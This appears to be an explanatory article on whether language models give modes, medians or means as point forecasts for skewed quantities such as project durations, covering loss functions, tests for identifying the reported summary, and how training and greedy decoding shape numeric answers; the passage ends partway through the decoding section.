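# Do language models report typical outcomes when decision makers need expected values?

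## What are the mode, median and mean of an uncertain quantity, and which does a decision need?

People who plan, insure or budget often have to use one number for an uncertain quantity, such as the cost of a building or the length of a repair. That number is usually the mode, the median or the mean. The three are nearly equal when the possible values spread evenly around a centre, but for most costs, durations and losses they differ, sometimes by a factor of four or more.

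Suppose a manager asks a language model how long it will take to move a company's database to a new server, and the record of similar jobs is good enough to establish how long they tend to take. Then 3.7 days, 10 days and 16.5 days can all be correct answers. The most likely duration is 3.7 days, the job is as likely to take more than 10 days as less, and the average over a great many such migrations would be 16.5 days. The manager sees one number and usually cannot tell which of these it is.

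A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues the text a user gives it, called the prompt. It works in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits. At each step, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can produce "8 days" on one run and "two weeks" on another. Software can also take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

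### The terms, and a migration with numbers attached

A probability distribution gives the possible values of a quantity and how probable they are. A forecaster's predictive distribution is the one the forecaster assigns to an outcome nobody knows yet. For a language model, "predictive distribution" can mean either the probabilities of the numbers the model could output or a distribution described in its text output, and the two may differ. A point forecast consists of one number.

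A quantity is skewed when its possible values stretch much further on one side than on the other. Durations are the standard example, because a job cannot take less than zero time but can last for months. Slides from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula describe effort in software work as "nearly always" skewed to the high side.

The mode is the most likely value. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The mean, or expected value, is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies, so the median is the 50% quantile and P90 is the 90% quantile. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, and its coverage is the share of outcomes that actually fall inside it.

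Now give the migration a lognormal distribution, a common model for durations and costs. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows the bell curve, which makes taking at least twice the median exactly as likely as taking at most half of it. Two numbers fix the shape: μ, the centre of the bell curve on the log scale, and σ, its spread there. Let the median be 10 days, so that μ = ln 10, and let σ = 1. Then:

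- mode = exp(μ − σ²) = 3.7 days
- median = exp(μ) = 10 days
- mean = exp(μ + σ²/2) = 16.5 days

The mean exceeds the median because equal steps on the log scale are unequal in days. Moving up one σ from 10 days gives 27, an increase of 17 days, while moving down one σ gives 3.7, a decrease of only 6. Slow migrations therefore raise the mean more than quick ones lower it. The mode falls below the median because the same step on the log scale covers fewer days at the low end, so probability is denser there.

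This migration has an 84% chance of taking longer than the mode and a 31% chance of taking longer than the mean. It has a 90% chance of finishing within 36 days (the P90), and its 90% prediction interval, with 5% on each side, runs from 1.9 to 52 days. The slowest tenth of such migrations would account for 39% of all the days spent, so a forecaster who ignores them can be right about most migrations but badly underestimate the average.

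Everything depends on σ. With the median held at 10 days, the formulas give:

| σ | Mode (days) | Median (days) | Mean (days) | Mean ÷ median | Chance of exceeding the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.8 | 10 | 11.3 | 1.13 | 40% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 10 | 16.5 | 1.65 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 10 | 30.8 | 3.08 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 10 | 73.9 | 7.39 | 16% |

The ratio of mean to median is exp(σ²/2), which grows slowly at first and then very fast as σ increases. For a routine job with σ near 0.5, the mean is about 13% higher than the median. At σ = 2, the mean is more than seven times the median, and the mode, at under five hours, is useless for planning.

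Records of finished projects show gaps of a similar size. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, divided actual by estimated cost for 4,677 IT projects. The ratio had a mode of about 1.0, a median of 1.0 and a mean of 1.8. The estimators had typically presented their figures as "most likely" cases, and the figures were good estimates of those, but they were far too low as averages because a minority of projects had extreme overruns. One small workflow job with a budget of $1,500 ended up costing $425,000. The sample leaves out terminated projects and firms unwilling to share their data, so the true mean is probably higher. Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, found a median ratio of exactly 1 and a mean of 1.81 in a separate set of software tasks. He concludes that developers estimate the median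 well and the mean badly, though he questions whether his one dataset represents the trade.

Neither dataset can distinguish estimators who knew about the bad cases and reported the middle from estimators who never considered the bad cases. A low answer from a language model is ambiguous in the same way. It may be a typical value from a sound predictive distribution, or the distribution itself may be wrong. For example, "10 days" is the median duration of the migration above, but it is also the mean of a more optimistic lognormal with the same σ and a median of 6.1 days. Asking for a different summary can fix a poorly chosen summary but not a wrong distribution.

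### The best number depends on the penalty for error

A loss function assigns a penalty to each forecasting error. A forecaster who has a predictive distribution and knows the loss function should report the number with the lowest expected loss, which depends on the loss function. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) is the formal source on the subject.

Under squared error, a miss of 20 days costs four times as much as a miss of 10. Large misses dominate, and the best report is the mean. (The derivative of the expected squared error with respect to the report x is 2(x − mean), which is zero only when x equals the mean.)

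Under absolute error, each day of error adds the same penalty. If the forecaster raises the report by one day, the error shrinks by a day when the outcome lies above the report and grows by a day when it lies below. Raising the report therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the report, so the forecaster should stop at the median.

The same reasoning applies when underestimates and overestimates have different costs. Suppose each day past the announced date costs $9,000 in penalties, and each day of finishing early costs $1,000 in idle staff. Moving the announced date later lowers the expected cost until the chance of overrunning falls to one in ten, so the best report is P90, or 36 days. In general, if an underestimate costs u per day and an overestimate costs o per day, the best report is the value with probability u/(u + o) below it.

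If all misses are equally bad, the best report is roughly the mode. It is not exactly the mode because a continuous quantity has zero probability of matching any single value, so the rule must count reports within some tolerance as hits. Gneiting shows that the best report is then the midpoint of the most probable interval of the permitted width. For the migration, a tolerance of one day either way gives 3.8 days, close to the mode, while a tolerance of five days gives 6.2. Tolerance can also be proportional. Gneiting cites a proposal by Henderson, Jones and Stare for predicting how long patients will live, in which any forecast within a factor of two counts as accurate. Under that rule, the best report for the migration is 10 days, the median. The best report therefore depends on whether closeness is measured in days or in ratios.

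Accurate reports of the mode are also harder to reward than those of the mean or median. Statisticians call a summary elicitable if some loss function makes it the uniquely best report. Heinrich-Mertsching (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, notes that the mean and median are elicitable. The mode is elicitable for counts, such as a number of whole days, but generally not for continuous quantities. The Bank of England's Inflation Report has still published the mode alongside the other two.

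Working out the expected penalties for the migration shows how the ranking of the three reports flips with the measure:

| Report | Root-mean-square error (days) | Average absolute error (days) | Average percentage error | Chance of being within one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 3.7 days | 25.1 | 13.2 | 68% | 13% |
| Median, 10 days | 22.6 | 11.3 | 113% | 8% |
| Mean, 16.5 days | 21.6 | 12.6 | 197% | 4% |

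The differences in squared and absolute error in this table are modest, so a forecaster can report the wrong summary for a long time without standing out on an average score, even when the reported number is off by a large factor. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023) gives a milder example, a skewed distribution with a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120. Reporting the mean instead of the median raised the expected absolute error only from 0.192 to 0.195.

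The other is the column for percentage error, which is the miss divided by the actual outcome. This measure strongly favours low forecasts, because a forecast that is too low can never miss by more than 100%, while one that is too high can miss by any percentage. For a lognormal quantity, the best report under this measure is exactly the mode. In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) gives the example of a lognormal series whose true distribution the forecaster knows. The best forecast is about 4.5 under squared error, about 2.5 under absolute error, and about 1 under percentage error. Businesses often use percentage error. Gneiting reproduces three surveys, from 1995, 2006 and 2007, in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used it.

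Gneiting also simulated what happens when evaluators choose an error measure without considering which quantity was forecast. A "statistician" who knew the true process behind a volatile asset price forecast its mean each day, while a "pessimist" forecast 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and the statistician's percentage error was about eighteen times the pessimist's. The statistician was better informed but scored worse because the mean does not generally minimize either measure.

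An ordinary request for a forecast, such as "How long will this migration take?", doesn't specify whether the answer should be a mode, median or mean. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, who pointed out that forecasters asked for their "best prediction" are rarely told what "best" means, so some may give means, some medians or modes, and others a quantile that reflects which error they consider worse.

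### Where the mean is needed

A decision most clearly needs the mean when consequences are proportional to the quantity and add up. If each day of migration costs the company $2,000, the expected bill is $2,000 times the mean duration, or about $33,000, and no other summary of the distribution gives that figure. As Bernhardsson writes, "Means add, but medians do not," so the expected total of several quantities is the sum of their means.

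Suppose an outside contractor offers to do the migration in exactly 12 days at the same daily rate. The in-house job has a median of 10 days and a 57% chance of finishing sooner than the contractor, but it costs more on average because its mean is 16.5 days. A manager who compared 10 with 12 would wrongly choose the in-house job, and more often than not the result would make that choice look right.

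The total time for 100 independent migrations will probably be within a couple of hundred days of 1,650 days, but a plan based on the median allows only 1,000. Rostami-Tabar gives a more extreme example from retail. When a product sells on fewer than half of all days, its median daily demand is zero, so a forecaster who minimises absolute error is right to forecast no sales at all.

During the 2022 outbreak of monkeypox (now called mpox), the forecasting platform Metaculus asked its users how many infections there would be that year. Metaculus combines forecasts by taking a median that gives recent ones more weight. Its headline "community prediction", based on 817 predictions by 203 users, was about 248,000 infections, the median of the combined distribution. That distribution gave a 10% chance of at least 4.95 million infections. Averaging over it up to the 95th percentile gives a mean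 of about 1.7 million, roughly seven times the headline figure. For deaths, the median was 541 and the mean was about 2,300.

The headline would have been a poor guide for a health agency deciding how much to spend on vaccine. The harm the agency was trying to prevent grows with the number of infections, and most of the expected harm came from scenarios that the median doesn't reflect. The forecasters had already included the large outbreak in their distributions, but the choice of summary left it out.

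But the mean was unreliable here. Extending the average from the 95th to the 99th percentile raises it from 1.7 to 4.7 million, so nearly two thirds of the larger figure comes from the top 5% of the distribution. The site asked users for a median and the two quartiles, and probably few of them thought hard about the worst 5% of outcomes. A few frivolous entries could also multiply the mean while barely changing the median. That is a fair reason for a public site to put the median at the top, but it could easily have shown both.

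The year turned out mild. WHO (2022), the World Health Organization's situation report, counted 82,624 laboratory-confirmed cases and 65 deaths up to 11 December, though confirmed cases understate infections. A low outcome is only weak evidence against a mean that rested on a small chance of an enormous outcome, because most outcomes of such a skewed quantity fall below the mean.

### Where the mean is the wrong target

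Many decisions don't involve adding up outcomes. Someone waiting at home for a delivery wants to know when it will probably arrive, and the median is a better guide to that because the rare parcel that arrives a month late inflates the mean. Even a 5% chance that an event never happens makes the mean waiting time infinite, but it shifts the median only a little.

A manager setting a deadline needs a quantile, chosen for the probability of meeting it. Promising the migration in 10 days gives a 50% chance of keeping the promise, and promising it in 36 days gives a 90% chance. Promising the mean, 16.5 days, gives a 69% chance, but that probability depends on the spread rather than on the manager's choice. For a lognormal, the chance of finishing within the mean time is 60% when σ is 0.5 and 84% when σ is 2.

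Government cost estimators routinely work this way. *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gives the example of a programme to buy 32 unmanned aircraft, with a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost for each component. The most likely costs sum to $2.47 billion. In a simulation that draws each component's cost at random from its range thousands of times, the total stays within that sum about 15% of the time. The median total is $2.61 billion, and a programme manager who wants to be 80% sure of having enough money should budget $2.79 billion. The right number here depends on how much the manager minds running out of money, not on the mean.

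Risk aversion is another reason not to rely on the mean alone. In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) retell the classic example, the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and receives 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. Each possible n contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 dollar to the expected payoff, and n has no upper limit, so the expected payoff is infinite. Yet few people would pay more than $20 to play. In 1738, Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people value money roughly by its logarithm, which makes the game worth only $4 to a player with no other wealth. Chen and Wang add that this doesn't fully solve the problem, since one can easily design another lottery whose expected logarithmic value is also infinite.

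Bernoulli's player still takes an average, but of the usefulness of the money rather than the money itself. The mean payoff is the wrong input for such a person, who should rank gambles by their medians if the payoff is lognormal and makes up the person's whole wealth. The same holds for an investor who puts all the proceeds back into the next round, because results then multiply instead of adding, and long-run growth follows the average of the logarithm. Repeated bets therefore call for the mean when results add, as they do for a company paying for a hundred migrations, but not when a gambler stakes everything each time. A small firm that would go under if its one migration ran past 60 days should care mostly about the chance of that, which is 3.7% in the running example.

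The hardest objection concerns quantities whose mean is unstable or does not exist. For some quantities, the chance of exceeding a large value x falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^α, so a smaller α means more frequent extremes. If α is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of α in that range, including 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and for nuclear accidents, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. Estimates for earthquake losses range from 0.6 to 1.5.

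Chen and Wang accept that the world contains a finite amount of money, which would give every real loss a finite mean, but they warn that capping a model can give varying or misleading results. For example, if losses start at $1 million and follow a power law with α = 0.7, capping them at $1 billion gives a mean of $24 million, and capping them at $1 trillion gives a mean of $208 million. The expected loss therefore depends mostly on where the cap is set, while the median is $2.7 million in both cases.

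Even when a mean exists, it can be too hard to estimate. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, calculate that with α near 1.13, an average needs about 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. As a cautious rule of thumb, they treat anything with α at or below 2.5 as unforecastable in practice. The fit by Flyvbjerg and colleagues puts IT cost overruns well below that threshold, with α of about 1.3 in this notation, so the mean exists but the variance does not. The most extreme overruns are even more frequent than the fit predicts. The average ratio of 1.8 that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found could be quite different in another sample of several thousand projects.

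However, an infinite mean can come from the choice of curve rather than from the data. Bernhardsson fitted a Student's t distribution to the logarithms of his software overruns and found that the implied mean overrun was infinite. Any Student's t on the log scale implies an infinite mean, because its tails shrink too slowly for the average to be finite. A lognormal fitted to the same tasks would have a finite mean. The typical task looks much the same under both curves, which differ on extremes that the dataset hardly contains.

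Taleb and colleagues conclude that forecasters of such quantities should give up on single numbers and study the tail. Their conclusion is persuasive for pandemics and wars, but less so for a database migration, where someone can cancel the job or buy a replacement system long before the cost becomes astronomical. For budgeting a migration, a rough mean is still much better than a precise mode. Even when the mean is unstable, the typical value is not a safe substitute. The median cyber loss is easy to estimate, but an insurer that priced its policies on it would go bankrupt. The insurer can instead use a set of high quantiles and state the largest loss it is prepared to cover.

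## How can one tell which of the three a forecaster is reporting?

A single forecast and its outcome can't show which of the three a forecaster is reporting. If a forecaster says the database migration will take 10 days and it takes 14, the 10 may have been a mode, a median, a mean or a bad guess. An evaluator needs to run one of two tests. The outcome test compares a large number of forecasts with their results, and the consistency test compares a single number with the whole distribution that the forecaster also states.

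### The outcome test

The evaluator collects forecasts made before the work began and waits until every job has finished. The evaluator then calculates the share of jobs that took longer than forecast, and the total actual duration divided by the total forecast duration. The middle columns below show the results that well-informed forecasters would produce for jobs like the migration (lognormal, with a median of 10 days and σ = 1). The right-hand columns are for less skewed jobs, with σ = 0.5.

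| Forecaster reports | Jobs over forecast, σ = 1 | Total actual ÷ total forecast, σ = 1 | Jobs over forecast, σ = 0.5 | Total actual ÷ total forecast, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 84% | 4.5 | 69% | 1.46 |
| Median | 50% | 1.65 | 50% | 1.13 |
| Mean | 31% | 1.0 | 40% | 1.0 |

Whatever the shape of the distribution, a forecaster is reporting medians if 50% of jobs run past the forecast, and means if the ratio of the average outcome to the average forecast is 1. For a mode, both figures depend on the spread. At σ = 2, for example, 98% of jobs would run past it, so an evaluator has to estimate the spread before recognising a mode.

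A hundred independent jobs are enough to tell the three apart at σ = 1. The shares have a standard error of four or five percentage points, and a forecaster who reports the mean will usually get a ratio between about 0.75 and 1.25. At σ = 0.5, the shares for the median and the mean differ by only ten points, about two standard errors. At σ = 2, the ratio is nearly useless because a few enormous jobs dominate the total. In most samples of a hundred such jobs, even a forecaster who reported the exact mean would seem to have forecast too high.

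The bigger weakness is that the test shows only where the forecasts fall in the distribution of outcomes, not why they fall there. Someone who wrongly believes that the median migration takes 3.7 days, and reports that median, gets the same 84% and 4.5 as someone who knows the true distribution and reports its mode. So does a contractor who knows the true distribution but quotes its 16% quantile, also 3.7 days, to win the job.

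### The consistency test

An evaluator can ask the forecaster for both a single number and a distribution, then check whether the number matches the distribution's mode, median or mean. This test doesn't require known outcomes, so it works on questions that won't resolve for years.

The standard application is to economists. Participants in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters predict US output growth and inflation, and also give the probability that each will fall within various ranges. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) compared the two kinds of answer in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*.

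Probabilities for ranges of outcomes limit the possible values of the median, mean and mode without fixing them exactly. Suppose a forecaster gives the migration a 45% chance of taking under 10 days, 25% of taking 10 to 20, 15% of 20 to 30, 10% of 30 to 40 and 5% of 40 to 50. The median must lie between 10 and 20 days, because the running total passes 50% there. The mean must lie between 10.5 days, if all the probability is at the bottom of each range, and 20.5, if it is all at the top. The mode is presumably under 10. A single forecast of 8 days fits only the mode, while 15 days fits the median and the mean equally well.

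Most of the economists' point predictions were close to the centre of their own distributions. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt, 2019) reports that they mostly fell within the limits for the mean, the median and the mode at once, so the test often couldn't show which one the economists were using. Predictions that departed from the forecaster's distribution tended to be more optimistic about the economy than any of the three. A forecaster may therefore be reporting none of them, and an evaluator who simply picks the nearest one would miss that.

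The consistency test has the opposite weakness to the outcome test, because a forecaster can be perfectly consistent and wrong. Using both tests can distinguish a poor choice of summary from a wrong belief. Suppose two forecasters both say "10 days" for every migration. Their outcome figures are identical, 50% and 1.65. The first states a distribution with a median of 10 days and a P90 of 36, and so has the right belief but reports its median. The second states a median of 6.1 days, a mean of 10 and a P90 of 22. It reports a mean, as a budget requires, but its distribution is too optimistic, since 22% of migrations run past the stated P90 instead of 10%.

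With a language model, the evaluator should ask for the number and the distribution in separate conversations. Otherwise the model can derive one answer from the other, and their agreement is weak evidence of which statistic it reports. The evaluator must also choose between the distribution the model describes and the distribution of its answers when asked the same question repeatedly, because a number could match the median of one and the mode of the other.

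Experimenters can remove the question of what people believe by telling them the true distribution. Kröger and Pierrot, in *What point of a distribution summarises point predictions?*, showed participants known distributions and asked for their best guess of the next random draw. Most guesses were close to the mean, the median or the mode, and the mode was the most frequent choice. Because participants saw the whole distribution, low guesses could not have come from failing to think of the bad cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which summary people choose than any survey of real forecasts, though guessing a random draw is very different from forecasting a software project. Dimitriadis and colleagues also cite a 1964 experiment by Peterson and Miller, in which participants predicted modes and medians accurately when they were paid for doing so but had trouble with means.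 Some people who give a typical value may therefore be unable to estimate the mean well even when they try.

### Compression, shared shocks and missing cases

Several things can distort the outcome test even when there are plenty of results. Compression is the easiest to overlook, because its errors can cancel across all the jobs. Suppose half of a company's migrations are small, with a median of 4 days, and half are large, with a median of 25, each with σ = 1. A forecaster who only partly sees the difference predicts 6.3 days for the small ones and 15.8 for the large ones. Exactly half of all the jobs run over, as they would if the forecasts were medians, but the share is 32% for the small jobs and 68% for the large ones. The ratio of actual to forecast totals is 1.04 for the small jobs, as if the forecaster were reporting means, and 2.6 for the large ones. No single summary accounts for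 both groups, and the evaluator can see this only by sorting the jobs by size or by forecast.

Shared shocks make a large sample about as informative as a small one. If every migration in a given year depends on the same supplier, one bad software release delays them all. Suppose a quarter of the variance on the log scale comes from a common factor. In a year when that factor is one standard deviation worse than usual, 72% of jobs will overrun a correct median, and in a year when it is one standard deviation better, 28% will. Adding jobs from the same year doesn't average out the common factor, so the evaluator needs data from more years or more suppliers.

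Missing cases can bias the test in either direction. An evaluator who checks after 20 days and counts only the finished migrations loses the slowest 24%. Among those left, only 34% exceed a correct median of 10 days, and the ratio of totals falls from 1.65 to 0.83. A forecaster who reports medians then looks like one who reports means and sets them too high. Selecting cases by their forecasts can instead make the forecasts look too low. If a company awards each job to the lowest of several bidders, it selects bids that were too low by accident, and the winners overrun more often than the bidders as a group would have.

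### A formal version of the outcome test

Dimitriadis and colleagues turned the outcome test into a statistical procedure that can detect compression. For example, they call a forecast rational as a forecast of the mean if nothing the forecaster knew at the time would have predicted its errors. Passing the test is necessary for rationality but doesn't prove it, because the evaluator can check only some of what the forecaster knew.

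To test whether a forecaster is reporting the mean, the evaluator scores each case as the forecast minus the outcome. For the median, the score is +1 if the outcome falls below the forecast and −1 if it falls above. In both tests, the scores should average zero, and the ordinary outcome test checks only this. The evaluator can also multiply each score by something the forecaster knew, such as the forecast itself or the person's current income. If the products average further from zero than chance would explain, the evaluator rejects that summary. Multiplying by the forecast detects the compression in the migration forecasts above, because the +1s are concentrated among the low forecasts and the −1s among the high ones.

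The mode is much harder to test. The usual way to build such a score is to take the slope of a loss function that the right report minimises, but the mode of a continuous quantity has no such loss function. Some other summaries also lack one but can be calculated from summaries that have one. For example, the variance can be calculated from the mean and the mean of the squares. *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval* (2018) proves that the mode cannot be obtained this way.

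Dimitriadis and colleagues' test for the mode is approximate. The density of outcomes is flat at its peak, so a forecast at the mode should have about as many outcomes just above it as just below. The test compares nearby outcomes on the two sides, gives distant ones almost no weight, and narrows the window as the sample grows. Because most outcomes barely count, its precision improves slowly, at best with roughly the 2/7 power of the sample size, compared with the square root for the mean and median. Halving the error takes four times as many forecasts for a mean and about eleven times as many for a mode. In simulations with 100 forecasts and the strongest skew they tried, the test rejected correct mode forecasts 7% to 10% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

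When the evaluator doesn't know which summary the forecasters had in mind, the procedure tests every weighted mixture of the three conditions and keeps those the data don't reject. If outcomes are symmetric, it should keep nearly all the mixtures, because the three summaries are then equal.

Dimitriadis and colleagues applied the test to a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which asks people, "What do you believe your annual earnings will be in four months?" They matched 3,916 answers, given by 2,628 people between 2015 and 2018, with what those people later reported earning. A low p-value in the table means that the answers are hard to reconcile with that summary.

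| Information used in the test | Mean | Median | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.008 | 0.401 | 0.737 |
| The forecast | 0.014 | below 0.001 | 0.768 |
| The forecast and current income | 0.031 | below 0.001 | 0.970 |

The simple test alone would have accepted these answers as medians. The median is rejected once the forecast is added to the test, because the chance of earning more than predicted depended on the amount predicted. Compression would produce such a dependence, although the p-values don't show its direction. The mode is the only one of the three that isn't rejected in any row.

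The failure to reject the mode is weaker evidence than it appears, because the mode test is the least able to reject a bad forecast. Dimitriadis and colleagues warn that a result like this can come from irrational forecasts and a weak test. When they split the sample by income, the answers of low earners fitted only the mode and mixtures close to it, while those of middle and high earners also fitted the mean. No mixture fitted the answers of younger people on low incomes. They also tested the hypothesis that respondents were deliberately leaning high or low, but it did not explain the answers of any group that had failed the earlier tests.

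Forecasts of US output growth by Federal Reserve staff gave the opposite result. They were consistent with means but not with medians or modes. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that economists' statistical models nearly always target the mean, so how a forecast is produced may determine which of the three it is. However, an earlier study by Reifschneider and Tulip concluded that the Fed's forecasts are best read as modes.

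### Error measures that reward the wrong summary

Published evaluations often give a single average error instead of the shares and ratios above, so the conclusion can depend on which error measure they use. Magne Jørgensen's *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias* examines a common measure of overrun, the average of (actual − estimate) ÷ actual. Even correct forecasts of the mean don't score zero on this measure.

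As with percentage error, the cause is that dividing by the actual duration lets quick jobs dominate the average. If a migration is forecast to take 16.5 days and takes only 2, the error is −725%. Jørgensen shows that a perfect forecast of the mean will appear too high by roughly the variance divided by the square of the mean. In his example, a project has a mean of 236 work-hours, a median of 209 and a mode of 162. Always estimating the mean gives an apparent underrun of 28%, while an estimate of about 185 hours looks unbiased.

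The migration is more skewed, so the distortion is larger. An estimator would have to say 6.1 days to look unbiased on this measure, when the mean is 16.5. Changing the denominator changes the result completely:

| Report | Average of (actual − estimate) ÷ actual | Average of (actual − estimate) ÷ estimate | Median of actual ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, 3.7 days | +39% | +348% | 2.7 |
| Median, 10 days | −65% | +65% | 1.0 |
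| Mean, 16.5 days | −172% | 0% | 0.6 |

An evaluator who divides by the actual duration will report that the forecasts in the middle row were 65% too high, and one who divides by the estimate will report that the same forecasts were 65% too low. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret a claim that a model "underestimates durations by 30%."

Jørgensen recommends dividing the error by the estimate, or not dividing it at all, when the forecasts are supposed to be means. For medians, he recommends the median error or the median of the log ratio. Squared error on the log scale, which some developers use as a training target, is also lowest at 10 days for the migration. He knows of no practical measure for the mode. An evaluator could check whether the right share of outcomes falls above the forecasts, but that requires knowing where the mode falls in the distribution, which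 is usually unknown.

Measures of the size of errors have the same problem as measures of their direction. Dividing the absolute error by the actual outcome favours low forecasts, as the previous section explained, and dividing it by the forecast favours high ones. Under the second rule, Gneiting's formula for the best report gives 27 days for the migration, far above the mean. In his simulation of a volatile asset price, an "optimist" who forecast 5 every day scored 0.87 on this measure, beating the well-informed statistician's 0.97 (lower is better). Gneiting then told the statistician the measure in advance so that she could fit her report to it. She did best by reporting more than twice the mean, which improved her score to 0.75. With the same knowledge of the asset, she did best under absolute error by reporting less than half the mean, which cut that error from 0.97 to 0.86. He concludes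 that whoever asks for a forecast should either announce the scoring rule beforehand or name the summary they want and score the forecast with a rule that matches it.

### What people mean by an estimate

It would be simpler to ask forecasters what their numbers stand for. Jørgensen, in *Communication of software cost estimates*, did this with 423 developers from fourteen companies in Romania, Ukraine and Poland, whom he paid their normal fees to estimate four programming tasks. Afterwards each developer chose the description closest to what they had meant:

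| Meaning of the estimate | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Ideal: the effort if there are no major problems, or almost no problems at all | 37% |
| Most likely effort | 27% |
| Median: more and less effort equally likely | 5% |
| Risk-averse: an amount they are unlikely to exceed | 9% |
| Hard to say, or something else | 22% |

Nearly two thirds of the surveyed developers meant either the most likely effort or something more optimistic. The survey can't show how many had the mean in mind, because it was not among the options and they would have had to choose "something else". Jørgensen also suspects that many developers didn't really know what they had meant and picked a description afterwards. Their estimates may not match those descriptions either. In the software records that Bernhardsson analysed, half of the tasks finished within the estimate, as one would expect if the estimates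 were medians, but hardly any of the surveyed developers chose that meaning.

Colleagues didn't agree with each other any more than strangers did. In the five companies with at least 20 participants, the share who meant an ideal case ranged from 24% to 50%. Only 43% of the developers said they always tell the recipient what their estimate means, and that figure is probably too high, since people tend to give the answer that sounds proper.

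Jørgensen had earlier used a consistency test on 42 software companies, mostly in Eastern Europe and India. Each company estimated the same two projects and then gave the probability of exceeding its own estimates. For the more complex project, 59% of the companies expected to exceed their own estimate, with 36% putting the probability above 80% and 23% putting it between 61% and 80%. Another 28% put it near even, and 13% put it at 40% or lower.

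He labelled these groups "ideal", "most likely", "median" and "risk-averse", but the labels are accurate only for work with moderate skew, so the probabilities are more informative. For the migration, an honest report of the mode has an 84% chance of being exceeded and would be labelled "ideal", while an honest report of the mean has a 31% chance and would be labelled "risk-averse". The probabilities also varied with the task, since the companies gave safer estimates for the simpler project.

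Very few of the companies had written down what they meant by their estimates. Jørgensen could work it out from the documentation of only seven, of which four gave medians, two gave most likely values and one gave a mean. Estimates of benefits are no clearer. Jørgensen reports in a set of slides, *The world is probabilistic and skewed*, that he read more than 100 cost-benefit plans for Norwegian IT projects and found none that explained what its estimated benefits stood for.

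Other fields have conventions, but they differ. Central banks' published inflation forecasts are almost always modes, according to a study by Knüppel and Schultefrankenfeld that Dimitriadis and colleagues cite. Metaculus shows a median at the top of the page. An ordinary regression model produces means, while one fitted to logarithms produces something closer to a median. PERT, a widely used planning method, asks experts for a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. It then adds the minimum, the maximum and four times the most likely value, and divides the total by six to get an approximate mean. A single project plan can therefore contain a column of modes and a column of means, both labelled "estimate".

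Language models learn from text in which the same word stands for several summaries and the writer seldom says which, so a model that imitates human estimates has no single convention to follow. If it learns the habits of each field, its inflation forecasts may resemble modes and its software estimates may resemble best cases. A test in one field would then not show what its numbers mean in another.

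## What inside a language model pulls its answer towards a typical value?

A model that has learned from inconsistent uses of the word "estimate" still has to output one number. Training on text gives it probabilities for many different numbers, later training on people's preferences changes those probabilities, and a decoding rule picks one of the numbers. Any of these steps can produce a low answer. If the decoding rule is the cause, the model may still contain the information needed for a mean, but if the training text is the cause, the model may never have had that information.

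### Training rewards matching what people write

Pretraining, the first stage of training, doesn't by itself favour typical values. The model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and its expected penalty is lowest when it gives each possible token, common or rare, a probability that matches how often that token comes next. The penalty at each step is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose texts with a certain beginning continue with "9" 30% of the time. A model that gives "9" a probability of q has an expected penalty of at least −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.3. A model that put all its probability on the most common continuation would incur an infinite penalty as soon as a different one appeared.

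But these are the frequencies of written numbers, not of outcomes. Text about database migrations includes plans, sales claims and complaints about disasters as well as records of how long jobs took. Suppose half of the durations in the text are plans that state the mode of the running example, 3.7 days, and the other half are real outcomes, with a mean of 16.5 days. A model that learned this text perfectly and averaged over its distribution exactly would answer 10.1 days, which is 39% too low. If people wrote mostly about disasters, the average would be too high.

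The penalty also doesn't depend on how far apart two numbers are. For example, if a model should answer the migration question with 9, 12, 15, 18 or 100 days, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, its mean answer should be 21.4 days. If it instead gives 100 days a probability of 0.05 and scales up the others to compensate, its average penalty per answer rises by just over 1%, but its mean falls by 20%, to 17.0 days. Pretraining therefore does little to correct an error in the probability that matters most for a budget.

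### Picking one number, digit by digit

Suppose the model has learned the correct five probabilities and writes one digit per token. The first digit is "9" with probability 0.30 and "1" with probability 0.70, because 12, 15, 18 and 100 all start with 1. Greedy decoding takes the "1". Of the four answers still possible, 12 is the most probable, so the next digit is "2". The model outputs 12, although the most likely answer was 9 and the mean is 21.4.

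It is a coincidence that 12 is the median, because greedy decoding first picks the leading digit with the highest total probability. This can also make the answer too high. Suppose 7, 8 and 9 days each had a probability of 0.20, and 100, 120 and 150 days had probabilities of 0.15, 0.13 and 0.12. The first digit would be 1, with a total probability of 0.40, and the model would output 100, although the median is 9 and the mean is 53.4.

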